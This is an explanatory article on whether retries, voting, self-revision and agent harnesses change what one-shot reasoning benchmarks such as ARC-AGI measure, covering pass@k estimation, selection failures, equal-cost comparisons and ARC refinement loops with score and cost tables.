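# Do retries and agent harnesses invalidate one-shot reasoning benchmarks?

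## What is a one-shot reasoning benchmark meant to measure?

A reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of problems used to compare how well AI systems reason. Designers built many of these tests for a system that reads a problem once and gives one answer. Current systems often draft several answers, test and revise them, and keep notes as they go. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, with software that carried forward only the model's own notes. It scored 99.9% with software that also preserved the model's earlier reasoning, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark. The network was the same both times, so at least one of the scores reflects something besides the network. Does a score that a system reaches by retrying and revising still measure the ability the designers meant to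 test?

Some vocabulary helps here. The model is the trained network, with fixed weights, that turns an input into an output. The harness (some writers say scaffold) is the software around it, which builds the prompts, supplies tools and memory, and decides when to retry or stop. A benchmark always scores the two together, even when the harness is a few lines of code that paste in the question and read off the answer. Test-time compute, or inference compute, is the computation a system spends while answering, as opposed to during training. Testers usually count it in dollars or in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. A verifier is anything that judges a candidate answer, such as a unit test for a program, a set of worked examples or another model. A one-shot test allows one attempt at a problem, with no feedback and no second submission. (The phrase has another use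 in the field, for a prompt that contains one worked example, which is a different matter.)

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score reflects the ability the test claims to measure. If a student takes a French vocabulary test with a dictionary, the marks will be high and may be repeatable, but they won't show how many words the student knows. The dictionary does no harm if the school only wants to find someone who can translate a letter. The validity of a score therefore depends on both the test conditions and what people want to conclude from the score. Most of the disagreement about retries and harnesses comes from differences in what people want to conclude.

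### What "one-shot" limits

The term "one-shot" combines several limits that a test can set separately. A test can restrict how many answers a system submits, what the system learns about its answers before submitting the last one, and how much thinking it does beforehand. In a school exam, for example, a pupil submits one set of answers and gets no feedback until the marks arrive, but may use any amount of scrap paper, cross everything out and start over.

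Most benchmarks resemble the examination, but without a time limit. In a typical set of mathematics or science questions, the model gives one final answer per problem and gets no feedback. The length of its working depends on the model and on the tester's settings. For example, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mentions Qwen3, a family of open-weight models with an explicit "thinking" mode and a reasoning budget that the tester can set.

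ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the two older tests in the ARC series, consist of puzzles on coloured grids, and their rules show the same pattern in writing. Under the testing policy of ARC Prize, a task goes in and an answer grid comes out, with no agent harness and, by default, no code execution or web search. People and machines alike get two attempts at each test input, according to ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*. Thinking is another matter: the testers deliberately run the same model at several reasoning levels. They set token limits model by model, and the only common ceiling is a budget of $10,000 per run, or about $83 a task on a set of 120. (Even that ceiling is soft, since the GPT-6 Astra runs on ARC-AGI-3 all cost more.)

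The same test rules allow very different amounts of reasoning. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of Google's Gemini 3 on one ARC-AGI-1 task. Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, and Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000, about 1,400 times as many.

The lack of a rule about thinking probably mattered little when the first puzzles came out, because language models in 2019 answered more or less at once. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) dates the discovery of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, to 2022. Such a rule would now restrict models a great deal, because models that reason this way perform well on ARC-AGI-1, while those that don't still perform poorly.

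Feedback is also hard to prevent. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that the organisers of the ARC-AGI-1 competitions reused the same 100 private tasks from 2020 to 2024 and gave out an estimated 10,000 scores on them. A single score gives a team little information, but a team that keeps the changes that raise its score and drops those that lower it is learning from the hidden tasks, even if its program never receives a score.

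### The ARC grid task

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) as a test that people and machines could take on equal terms. In each task, the test-taker sees a few demonstration pairs, typically two to five, each made of an input grid and the output grid that a hidden rule produces from it. The test-taker then sees a test input and has to produce its output, choosing the size of the grid and the colour of every cell. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, in ten colours, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong.

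ARC-AGI tasks require no language or facts about the world, only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, such as the idea of an object, counting small numbers and simple geometry. Children have most of this knowledge before they are four. People spend about half a minute on an ARC-AGI-1 task and a few minutes on an ARC-AGI-2 task.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* gives an example that is about as simple as the format allows. Numbers stand for colours, 0 is the background, and a slash separates the top row from the bottom row.

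| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Demonstration 2 | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Demonstration 3 | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
| Test | 0 0 / 0 8 | to be found |

In the first pair, one cell of colour 1 becomes a whole grid of colour 1. The second and third pairs do the same with colours 4 and 6, starting from a different corner. The obvious rule is to fill the grid with the one colour that appears, which gives the correct test answer of four cells of colour 8.

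Even here, more than one rule fits the demonstrations. The coloured cell is in the left column in all three, so they are consistent with the rule "fill the grid with the colour in the left column". In the test input, the coloured cell is on the right and the left column contains only background, so applying this rule produces an empty grid, which is wrong. Few people would consider the rule for long, and the sense that it is the worse guess is part of what the puzzle tests. A second attempt helps somewhat when two readings are both reasonable.

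The example also shows why ARC suits iteration. A system can test a candidate rule by applying it to the three demonstration inputs and comparing the results with the given outputs. Every task therefore comes with a verifier, and a system can reject a hundred bad rules without using either of its two attempts. The verifier is imperfect, since the left-column rule would pass, but a multiple-choice chemistry question provides no comparable way to check an answer before submitting it.

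### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

Chollet built the test around a definition. Intelligence, for Chollet, is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and the level of skill it happens to have is a different thing. Leaving out some weights, the formula is:

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill reached × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are what a system knows about a task at the start, and experience is the information it gains about the task while learning. Generalisation difficulty measures how far the test situations go beyond the training situations. Chollet defines it roughly as the share of the information in a good solution that is missing from the best solution to the training situations. The full version also weights tasks by their value and averages over the different courses of training that could lead to the same skill.

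If two chess players start with the same knowledge and reach the same rating, one after 200 games and the other after 200,000, the first is much more intelligent by Chollet's definition. A tournament will not reveal this difference.

This is why he gives little weight to skill that comes from unlimited experience or built-in knowledge. An engineer who studies a task and writes a program to perform it has built in the solution as a prior, so the program's skill reflects the engineer's intelligence. A lookup table can reach the same skill through experience alone if someone fills it with the right responses to a dense enough sample of situations. Both can perform the task arbitrarily well, but they fail as soon as it changes. ARC Prize now says that unlimited priors or training data let developers "buy" levels of skill, which masks how well the system itself generalises. Each ARC task therefore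 uses a new rule, so that stored answers don't help, and gives only a handful of demonstrations, to limit experience.

Whether ARC scores track this ability is an empirical question, and Chollet listed the test's lack of established validity among its weaknesses. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved 20% of the private tasks. When Chollet and colleagues pooled that year's entries, they found that 49% of the tasks had been solved by at least one team. The successful entries mostly used brute-force search, trying large numbers of small programs until one fitted. So a machine with very little of the intended ability might pass nearly half the test through repeated attempts, even without a language model.

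*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient skill acquisition is one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether intelligence reduces to it. That reservation seems fair, but ARC could still properly measure this one manifestation.

For the question of retries, it matters more that the formula's denominator has no term for computation. Chollet discussed other kinds of efficiency but left them out. Read literally, the formula treats a system that writes 138,000 tokens about three demonstration pairs as having used no more experience than one that writes 96, so the extra tokens don't lower its score. ARC Prize has since reported cost alongside accuracy, starting with ARC-AGI-2, arguing in *ARC-AGI-2* that exhaustive search could eventually solve the puzzles but "would not represent true intelligence". ARC-AGI-3, however, measures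 efficiency by the number of moves a player makes in the game, and the ARC Prize Foundation does not count reasoning steps, tool calls or retries inside the system as moves. Counting only moves is closer to the 2019 formula, while reporting cost is closer to the ordinary intuition that trying everything is not clever.

Mathematics tests have a simpler purpose, because people who consult the scores mostly want to know whether a system can solve the problems at all. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, reports a score of 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. A mathematician who finds a proof on the fortieth try has still proved the theorem, even if they read a lot of mathematics first. Chollet accepts that when performing the task is itself the goal, skill at the task is the right thing to measure. Retries can still spoil a mathematics score, but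 in a narrower way, when the system can keep submitting answers until one is right.

Tests of expert knowledge have the same target, but different conditions can undermine them. If a model never learned what an obscure enzyme does, another hour of thinking probably won't help, but a web search might find the answer in seconds. The condition to watch in a knowledge test is therefore access to tools, while for ARC it is the amount of search and, before that, the amount of practice on similar puzzles.

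### A ladder of iteration

The ways of iterating can be roughly ordered by how much they change the test conditions, from least to most. Real systems often combine several of them.

The lowest level is longer thinking, in which the model writes more before it answers. A controller can force this by blocking the marker that would end the text, or by adding a request to criticise what the model has written so far. Hariri and colleagues point out that a model working on a single draft has no other draft to turn to, so if it misreads the problem early on, it can recover only by correcting itself within that draft.

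The next step up is to sample many answers and take a vote. The harness puts the same question to the model, say, forty times and submits the most common answer. This works well when right answers agree and wrong ones vary, but badly when the model tends to repeat the same mistake. A verifier can choose the answer instead, and some systems score unfinished drafts and abandon the weak ones early. All of this uses more compute, but very little changes for the benchmark, because the system still submits one answer and gets no feedback.

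Revision after feedback is a bigger step, because the system learns something between drafts. It proposes an answer, gets a signal about its quality and revises it, a process Chollet and colleagues call a refinement loop. In the versions they describe for ARC, the system generates many candidate programs, analyses what went wrong with them, and repeats this until a program reproduces every demonstration output. Anyone who takes the test may use the demonstration pairs for feedback, because they are part of the problem. But a one-shot test does not provide oracle feedback, which is information from the benchmark's answer key about whether a submission is correct.

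A harness can go further and give the model tools and memory. ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model run its own code. For one maze-like game with guards, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. The people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

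At the top level, several agents, which may be copies of one model or different models, divide the work. For example, one proposes a solution, another looks for faults and another decides what to submit. The score then describes the group as a whole. At every level, Hariri and colleagues would treat the test as one of the whole inference system, including the prompt, the verifier, the stopping rule and the budget.

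The rungs can be hard to tell apart from the outside. Chollet and colleagues expect providers to build general-purpose refinement into their commercial models, behind the interface that customers and testers use. A tester would then send one question and receive one answer, as in any one-shot test, and might be unable to find out how many drafts the system produced in between.

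## How do retrying and refining raise a score?

A system that retries has to produce a correct answer at some point, and then something has to pick that answer out from the wrong ones. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) calls the share of problems with at least one correct attempt coverage. Picking out the correct attempt is usually called selection. A login page handles selection for someone guessing a forgotten password, because it accepts only the right one, but someone guessing the year of a battle has to choose which guess to write down.

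### Finding a correct answer

Suppose a model has the same chance p of solving a problem each time it tries, and its attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with p = 0.2 solves the problem 20% of the time in one attempt and at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time, without learning anything between attempts. If a selector picks a correct answer 60% of the time when one exists, the whole system submits a correct answer 54% of the time (0.89 × 0.6). In more than a third of cases, at least one attempt is correct but the system submits a wrong answer.

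The formula applies to one problem at a time, and benchmarks mix easy problems with hard ones. If p is 0.4 for half of the problems and zero for the rest, the average score for one attempt is still 20%, but pass@10 is only about 50%, because retrying never solves the problems where p is zero. Two models with the same one-shot score can therefore gain very different amounts from retries.

Testers don't know p, so they have to estimate pass@k from samples. If they draw n samples for a problem and c of them are correct, the standard estimate is

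1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain no correct answer. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used this estimate with 200 samples per problem, and showed that the obvious shortcut of putting c/n in place of p is biased. It comes out too low on average. For example, if one of ten samples is correct, the shortcut puts pass@10 at 65%, although those very ten attempts did include a success.

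The same paper, which introduced OpenAI's early programming model Codex, shows how much a score can depend on how the answer is selected. A version called Codex-S solved 37.7% of 164 short programming problems with one sample, and 77.5% had at least one correct program among 100 samples. Submitting only the sample with the highest average log-probability per token gave a score of 44.5%. According to the paper, pass@k is what a system would score if an oracle who already knew the unit tests chose its answer. Presenting pass@100 as a system's accuracy therefore includes oracle feedback in the score.

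### Coverage grows faster than selection

Brown and colleagues sampled 2024 models up to 10,000 times per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from open-source software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. But the researchers used the benchmark's own tests to identify the working fixes, so a programmer with a new bug and no such tests could not count on a 56% success rate.

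On MATH, a set of mathematics word problems, the system had no tests to check answers with. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample was correct, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried to select the correct answers by voting and with a reward model, a network trained to score answers. Over the same range, the largest improvement in the share of problems answered correctly was from 40.50% to 41.41%, so the system still submitted a wrong answer to more than half of the problems.

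The gap seems smaller for recent reasoning models, although the problems and sample counts differ too much for a close comparison. Hariri and colleagues drew 80 responses to each of 120 competition problems from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507. A single response was correct 75.56% of the time, and pass@80 was 91.67%. Voting over all 80 responses scored 78.33%. Choosing the response with the highest average log probability per token scored 65.83%, about ten points worse than choosing at random.

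They also tested a better selector on 186 newer problems, with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scoring each response without access to the reference answer. Across the four sets of responses they compared, the selector's accuracy was still 8 to 16 percentage points below pass@80. Choosing the response with the highest score can select a wrong answer that the scorer overrated, and a larger pool contains more of these answers.

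### When voting hurts

Voting picks the most common answer among several samples, so it needs no tests and no second model. The winning answer can have less than half of the votes, which is why Hariri and colleagues prefer the term "plurality voting", though most papers call it "majority voting". A correct answer that appears in only 30% of samples can still win if each wrong answer appears less often.

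Now suppose that the correct answer appears in 30% of samples, one particular wrong answer appears in 40%, and the remaining 30% are all different. With 100 votes, the correct answer wins only about 11% of the time, and with 400 it wins less than 1% of the time. Extra votes make the system more likely to return the model's most common answer, which in this case is wrong. With only three votes, the correct answer wins about 32% of the time, slightly more often than with a single sample, because voting removes some of the scattered answers.

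Voting also stops improving sooner than pass@k, because more votes change nothing once the most common answer is clear, while one rare success can still raise pass@k. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) estimates that identifying the more common of the two leading answers with 95% confidence takes up to about 4/d² samples, where d is the difference between their frequencies. A difference of ten percentage points would take up to about 400 samples.

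Over a whole benchmark, more votes can first raise the score and then lower it. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* when GPT-3.5 answered multiple-choice physics questions. Extra votes helped on questions where the model's most likely answer was correct and hurt where it was wrong, and the two effects grew at different speeds.

*When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) gives an example using questions with two possible answers, where the model is right with probability 0.8 on 60% of the questions and 0.3 on the other 40%. Accuracy is 60% with one vote, 62.4% with three and 63.0% with five. With more votes, it falls back towards 60%, as the system gets closer to answering all of the easier questions correctly and all of the harder ones wrongly. With unlimited votes, the system would score the same as with one, but it would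 fail on the same questions every time.

Liu also proves that testers with J samples per question can work out the accuracy of voting with up to J votes, but not with more votes unless they make further assumptions. For example, testers with only five samples per question can't tell from those samples alone whether fifty votes would help.

### Revision with an outside signal

In revision, unlike sampling, each attempt depends on earlier ones. In programming, the model writes a program, and the harness runs it on some tests. If a test fails, the harness sends the model the program and the error message in a new prompt, and the model tries to correct the program. This continues until the tests pass or the budget runs out.

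The tests do two jobs in this loop. They handle selection, because the loop stops at a program that passes. They also give the model information, which may raise its chance of success on the next attempt. Plain sampling with the same tests already has the first benefit, so only the second is a gain from revision itself. (The demonstration pairs in an ARC task can do both jobs too.)

Some models gain more from feedback than others. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) gave models up to ten rounds of feedback from running their code. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini kept improving over many rounds, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini, which don't reason at length before answering, often stopped improving after one or two. This suggests that using error messages is a separate ability, which a one-shot test doesn't measure directly.

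The quality of the feedback matters at least as much, and a model that can rarely solve a problem is not much help in checking another model's solution. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) compared feedback from another model with feedback on whether the answer was correct. On the hard mathematics benchmark OmniMath, GPT-5 reached 82.8% when told whether its answers were correct, but 74.5% with feedback from the weaker GPT-5 mini. On an easier mathematics test and a programming test, where both models did well, GPT-5 mini's feedback worked as well as the correctness signal or slightly better.

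Feedback can also give away most of the solution. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 domains, including law and the humanities, and graded each answer against a checklist of about ten items. When Claude Opus 4.1 was told which items it had missed, its score rose by 79.7 points in five turns, to 98.4%. The checklist is a form of answer key, so this result shows how well the model follows corrections. Vaguer feedback helped much less in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026), where a teacher model commented on the answers over several turns and very rarely gave away the solution. GPT-5 and the Gemini 2.5 models still failed many of the problems, which included ARC-AGI tasks.

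### Revision without an outside signal

Without tests or a teacher, the model has to find its own mistakes. The harness typically asks it to answer, criticise the answer, and then use the criticism to answer again. It seems odd that a model could know enough to correct its answer but not enough to get it right the first time. One possible explanation is that checking is often easier than solving, as with a crossword clue that makes sense only once the answer is in place.

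Models in 2023 mostly failed to improve their answers by correcting themselves. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of self-correction and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. When GPT-3.5 changed an answer on GSM8K, it was more likely to replace a correct answer with a wrong one than the reverse.

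Earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction, but Huang and colleagues found that some of these gains depended on the answer key. The harness in those experiments stopped as soon as an answer was correct, so revision could fix wrong answers but never spoil correct ones. Under this rule, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. Each question has five options, so replacing the model's retries with random guesses among the options not yet ruled out would have raised its score to about 88% after two retries, which means guessing could account for most of the gain.

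Current models do better, but mainly on problems where they can check an answer by themselves. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on several tasks without outside feedback. In one task, SAT, the model has to find values that make a logical formula true, which are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 75.64% to 93.59%, and on average self-correction removed about two thirds of the errors. The models changed a correct answer to a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases.

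When Gemini 2.5 Pro revised its answers to multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, it changed 10.56% of them from wrong to right and 9.32% from right to wrong, so its score rose only from 34.16% to 35.40%. A likely reason, according to the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a model's criticism of its own answer can't supply knowledge the model lacks. Stav and colleagues also suggest that strong models have less to gain because they already correct themselves while reasoning. If so, these models' one-shot scores already include some revision.

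The results for open-ended work were worse, at least in 2025. In RefineBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only 1.8 points over five turns without guidance, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. Lee and colleagues conclude that models often struggle to identify which parts of an answer need correcting.

Newer models can benefit from further rounds. *Cognitive Demand Steering for Adaptive Meta-Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) allowed up to 12 rounds of reasoning and found that the accuracy of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rose with the number of rounds. The paper warns that once a model has settled the main uncertainty, more rounds may lead to needless changes. Qin, Cao and Xie (2026), in *ATLAS*, compared several methods using Claude Sonnet 4.6:

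| Method | HLE-Verified | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 48.0% | 77.1% | 83.3% |
| Revision, model may stop early | 53.0% | 80.6% | 82.8% |
| Revision, all rounds forced | 58.0% | 82.3% | 85.4% |
| Independent attempts, combined by the model | 56.0% | 82.3% | 85.9% |

The three benchmarks consist of expert questions, programming problems and graduate-level science questions. Revision helped on the first two, so the 2023 finding no longer holds in general. Revision helped more when the model could not stop early, presumably because a model that could stop sometimes accepted a wrong draft. On GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions, the differences amount to only a few.

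In the method in the last row, each attempt starts from scratch, and a second copy of the model reads the attempts, decides whether it needs another and writes the final answer. The scores are close to those of forced revision, so perhaps much of the benefit of revision comes from having several attempts to look at rather than from revising itself. Qin and colleagues also report that this method makes far fewer calls to the model than forced revision does.

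### Comparison at equal cost

A method that calls a model nine times should beat nine plain samples before anyone credits its design. Huang and colleagues applied this test to multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model criticise each other's answers. On GSM8K, a single answer from GPT-3.5 was correct 76.7% of the time. A debate that used nine responses reached 83.0%, but a simple vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

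A fair comparison also requires the first prompt to contain the same task instructions as the request to revise. In a writing test called CommonGen-Hard, self-correction had raised a score from 44.0 to 67.0, but the request to revise contained better instructions than the original prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the better instructions into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

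Nor is counting calls enough. Hariri and colleagues count everything the system does to reach an answer, including discarded drafts, the scoring of candidates and the work of deciding when to stop. The prices of different models can also reverse a comparison. Brown and colleagues ran three models in the same harness on SWE-bench Lite. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct cost $10.80 in total and solved 29.62% of the issues, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and solved 26.70%. (The score for five attempts is again coverage, with the benchmark's tests choosing the fix.)

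By this standard, much of the evidence for self-correction is incomplete. Stav and colleagues compare two or three calls with one and leave voting and other sampling methods to future work. Checking probably explains a good part of their gains on SAT, because the gains are very large and the models changed very few correct answers to wrong ones. A gain of one or two points on Humanity's Last Exam could come from sampling a second answer.

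### An audit of search gains

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in unusual detail in *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*. They used DisasterBench, in which a model plans how to respond to a request about a disaster by connecting some of 26 software tools. These include one for mapping changes in an area and one for assessing damage to buildings. A plan counts as correct only if it exactly matches a reference plan validated by experts. The comparison covered 183 tasks and two fairly small models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-9B.

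GPT-4o-mini had about 240,000 tokens per task under each of four procedures. The first was plain independent sampling. The second was a tree search, which is meant to explore partial solutions and build on the promising ones. The third was a broader search that combined several techniques, such as rephrasing the problem and splitting it into parts. The fourth was a control that used the tree search's prompt for independent sampling. All four procedures used voting to choose the final plan.

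| Procedure (GPT-4o-mini, 183 tasks) | Correct plan found | Correct plan submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 139 | 121 |
| Tree search | 153 | 131 |
| Broader search | 146 | 123 |
| Independent sampling with the tree search's prompt | 154 | 129 |

The prompt accounts for the gain in the first two rows, where tree search found correct plans for 14 more tasks with the same resources. The control found them for 15 more without building a tree. In the tested configuration, the "tree search" didn't search in the ordinary sense, because it wrote one complete plan after another without using the earlier ones. Chen and colleagues don't conclude that tree search is useless, since this one wasn't adaptive, but the result is a good reason to distrust a method's name as an explanation for its score.

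The audit also traced where the system lost correct plans. Across eleven sets of candidates from the two models, the system found a correct plan but submitted a wrong one on 18 to 34 tasks per set. An automatic check of whether the tools fitted together never removed the last correct plan, and all of the losses occurred in the vote, including a few ties. With the help of a language model, the researchers examined 60 of the winning plans marked wrong and found real mistakes in 57, which suggests that exact matching rarely rejected an equally good plan.

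More sampling did little to fix this. With GPT-4o-mini, tree search reached its final total of 131 correct submitted plans after eight samples per task, while the number of tasks with a correct plan somewhere in the pool kept growing. When a model repeats a mistake, each repetition adds a vote for it. In two runs of independent sampling with Qwen3.5-9B, a wrong plan outvoted a correct one on the same 25 tasks both times, and on 24 of them it was the same wrong plan.

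A verifier that read the tool specifications and chose among the three leading plans for each task did not solve the problem either. In 181 cases, the vote was wrong but one of those three plans was correct. The verifier picked the correct plan in 90 of them, compared with 66 expected by chance, so it had some ability to recognise a correct plan. But it also overturned 175 correct decisions, because the vote was right more often than wrong, which left more correct decisions to overturn than wrong ones to fix. Letting it intervene only in close votes removed most of the harm but produced no reliable gain.

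The study covers one benchmark and no frontier model, so its numbers may not carry over to current systems. Its method still applies to them, because anyone with the saved samples can report how often a system found a correct answer and how often it submitted one, and can run a control with the same prompt.

### What a score shows about the model

Pass@k shows only that a correct answer is among the model's possible outputs. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing gives a pass@10 of 94%. Brown and colleagues found that Pythia-160M, a tiny language model, solved 0.27% of MATH problems in one attempt but 57% in 10,000 attempts. The model probably couldn't do competition mathematics in any useful sense. A more capable model's rare successes can still come from sound reasoning. Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's solutions to GSM8K problems with correct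 final answers and found that the reasoning was sound in over 90%, even on problems the model seldom solved. When a checker can confirm the whole solution, as with a formal proof, one success in 10,000 attempts shows that the model can produce it.

A voting score gives better evidence about the model alone, because no outside information enters after the question. It measures how often the model's most common answer is correct, not how reliable a single run is. To measure reliability, testers can count the problems that a model solves every time. Hariri and colleagues tested 20 model configurations on competition problems. The median configuration solved 82% of problems at least once in 80 attempts, and 15% in all 80.

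Unaided revision also relies only on the model, including its ability to judge its own work. Before crediting a higher score to that judgement, a tester has to subtract the gain that the same number of fresh attempts would have produced, and check how many correct answers the model changed to wrong ones.

When a model gets feedback from tests or another source, its score depends on both the model and the feedback. This is fine if users will have the same feedback, as programmers do when they run their code, and the score may then predict practical performance better than a one-shot score would. If the feedback comes from the answer key, the score measures how well the model uses corrections that nobody could give it on an unsolved problem.

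## What did refinement loops do to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2?

Harnesses that propose rules and check them have raised some models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 several-fold. In most cases a newer model then did as well or better in a single call, sometimes within months. Both benchmarks are now nearly saturated. ARC Prize's *Results*, which runs to November 2026, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. The loops' share of the rise is harder to determine, because the models were improving at the same time and had probably been trained on similar puzzles.

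### One loop, step by step

*Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026), by the AI company Imbue, describes one such loop in detail. A model writes each candidate rule as a Python program that turns an input grid into an output grid. The loop always starts from a program that returns its input unchanged. The harness runs it on the demonstration inputs and compares the results with the given outputs, cell by cell.

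In the fill-the-grid puzzle, for example, the first demonstration turns 1 0 / 0 0 into 1 1 / 1 1. The starting program leaves the grid unchanged, so it gets one cell in four right. The harness sends the model the puzzle, the program, its accuracy on each demonstration and a copy of each output with the wrong cells highlighted. The model explains the rule in words and then writes a new program. Perhaps this one spreads the colour along its row, which makes two cells right and leaves only the other row highlighted. The next version fills the whole grid and reproduces every demonstration output. The harness then runs it on the test input and submits the result.

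Imbue's harness keeps a pool of programs instead of a single draft. It picks one to revise, favouring those with higher scores, and prompts the model for either a small change or a complete rethink. A quarter of the time, it shows the model three programs and prompts it to write one that combines their ideas. The process stops after 16 rounds, or earlier if two programs score above a threshold. Because ARC allows two attempts, the harness submits the two best-scoring outputs that differ from each other.

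None of this uses the answer key, because the demonstrations are part of the question. But a program can fit the demonstrations and still be wrong, like the left-column rule in the fill-the-grid puzzle. In Imbue's example from ARC-AGI-2, all three demonstrations have a red dividing line with a pattern to its left. One test input has a yellow line instead, and another has a green line with the pattern on its right. A program that looks for a red line fits every demonstration but fails the test. For this reason, only 90% of a program's score in Imbue's harness depends on the demonstrations. Another 7% is a model's opinion of how well the program applies to the test inputs, and 3% rewards short programs with few constants, such as fixed colours. The model's opinion is a form of unaided self-criticism, since nothing outside the system can confirm it.

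### What the check contributes

Suppose that, on some task, 2% of the programs a model writes are right and another 1% fit the demonstrations but fail the test. If the harness samples 200 programs, about six should fit the demonstrations, four of them right and two wrong. The chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.97^200, or 99.8%. If the harness submits one of the fitting programs at random, it will be right about two times in three. The success rate has risen from 2% to about 67%, although the model is no better at writing programs. A larger sample won't raise it much further, because the demonstrations don't distinguish the right programs from the wrong ones that fit.

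The second attempt helps a lot if the wrong programs all share one misreading, because they then produce the same wrong output and the harness can submit both that output and the right one. It then succeeds whenever the sample contains at least one right program, which happens 98% of the time. With two attempts but no check, the model would succeed only 4% of the time.

In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, Moghe and Chin (2026) measured how well the check works. They ran DeepSeek V3.2, with its thinking mode off, on the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. In their basic harness, five agents describe the patterns they find in the demonstrations, and another agent turns these descriptions into a program. Choosing programs by their accuracy on the demonstrations achieved about 95% of what a perfect selector could have with the same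 candidates. When the harness failed, it usually had not produced a correct program.

The model scored 15.5% in one call, 30% with a structured prompt for step-by-step reasoning, and 57.5% in the basic harness, which cost $0.25 a task. Turning off revision after failed demonstrations lowered the score by only 0.75 points. An extended harness, which could start new agents to look for a different pattern after a failure, reached 67.25% at $0.62 a task. At least for this model, trying new ideas about the rule helped much more than repairing an existing program.

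### ARC-AGI-1: scores and costs

| Year | System | Method | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | First contest's winner | Brute-force program search | 20% | – |
| 2024 | Greenblatt, with GPT-4o | 2,048 programs, checked on the demonstrations | 43% | about $400 |
| 2024 | Berman, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Evolution of Python programs | 53.6% | $29 |
| 2024 | OpenAI's o3 preview | 6 samples | 75.7% | $26 |
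| 2024 | OpenAI's o3 preview | 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| 2025 | Pang | Evolution of Python programs, with a library | 77.1% | $2.56 |
| 2025 | Berman, with Grok-4 | Evolution of instructions in ordinary language | 79.6% | $8.42 |
| 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | One call | 89.0% | $0.02 |
| 2026 | GPT-6.2 | One call | 98.5% | – |

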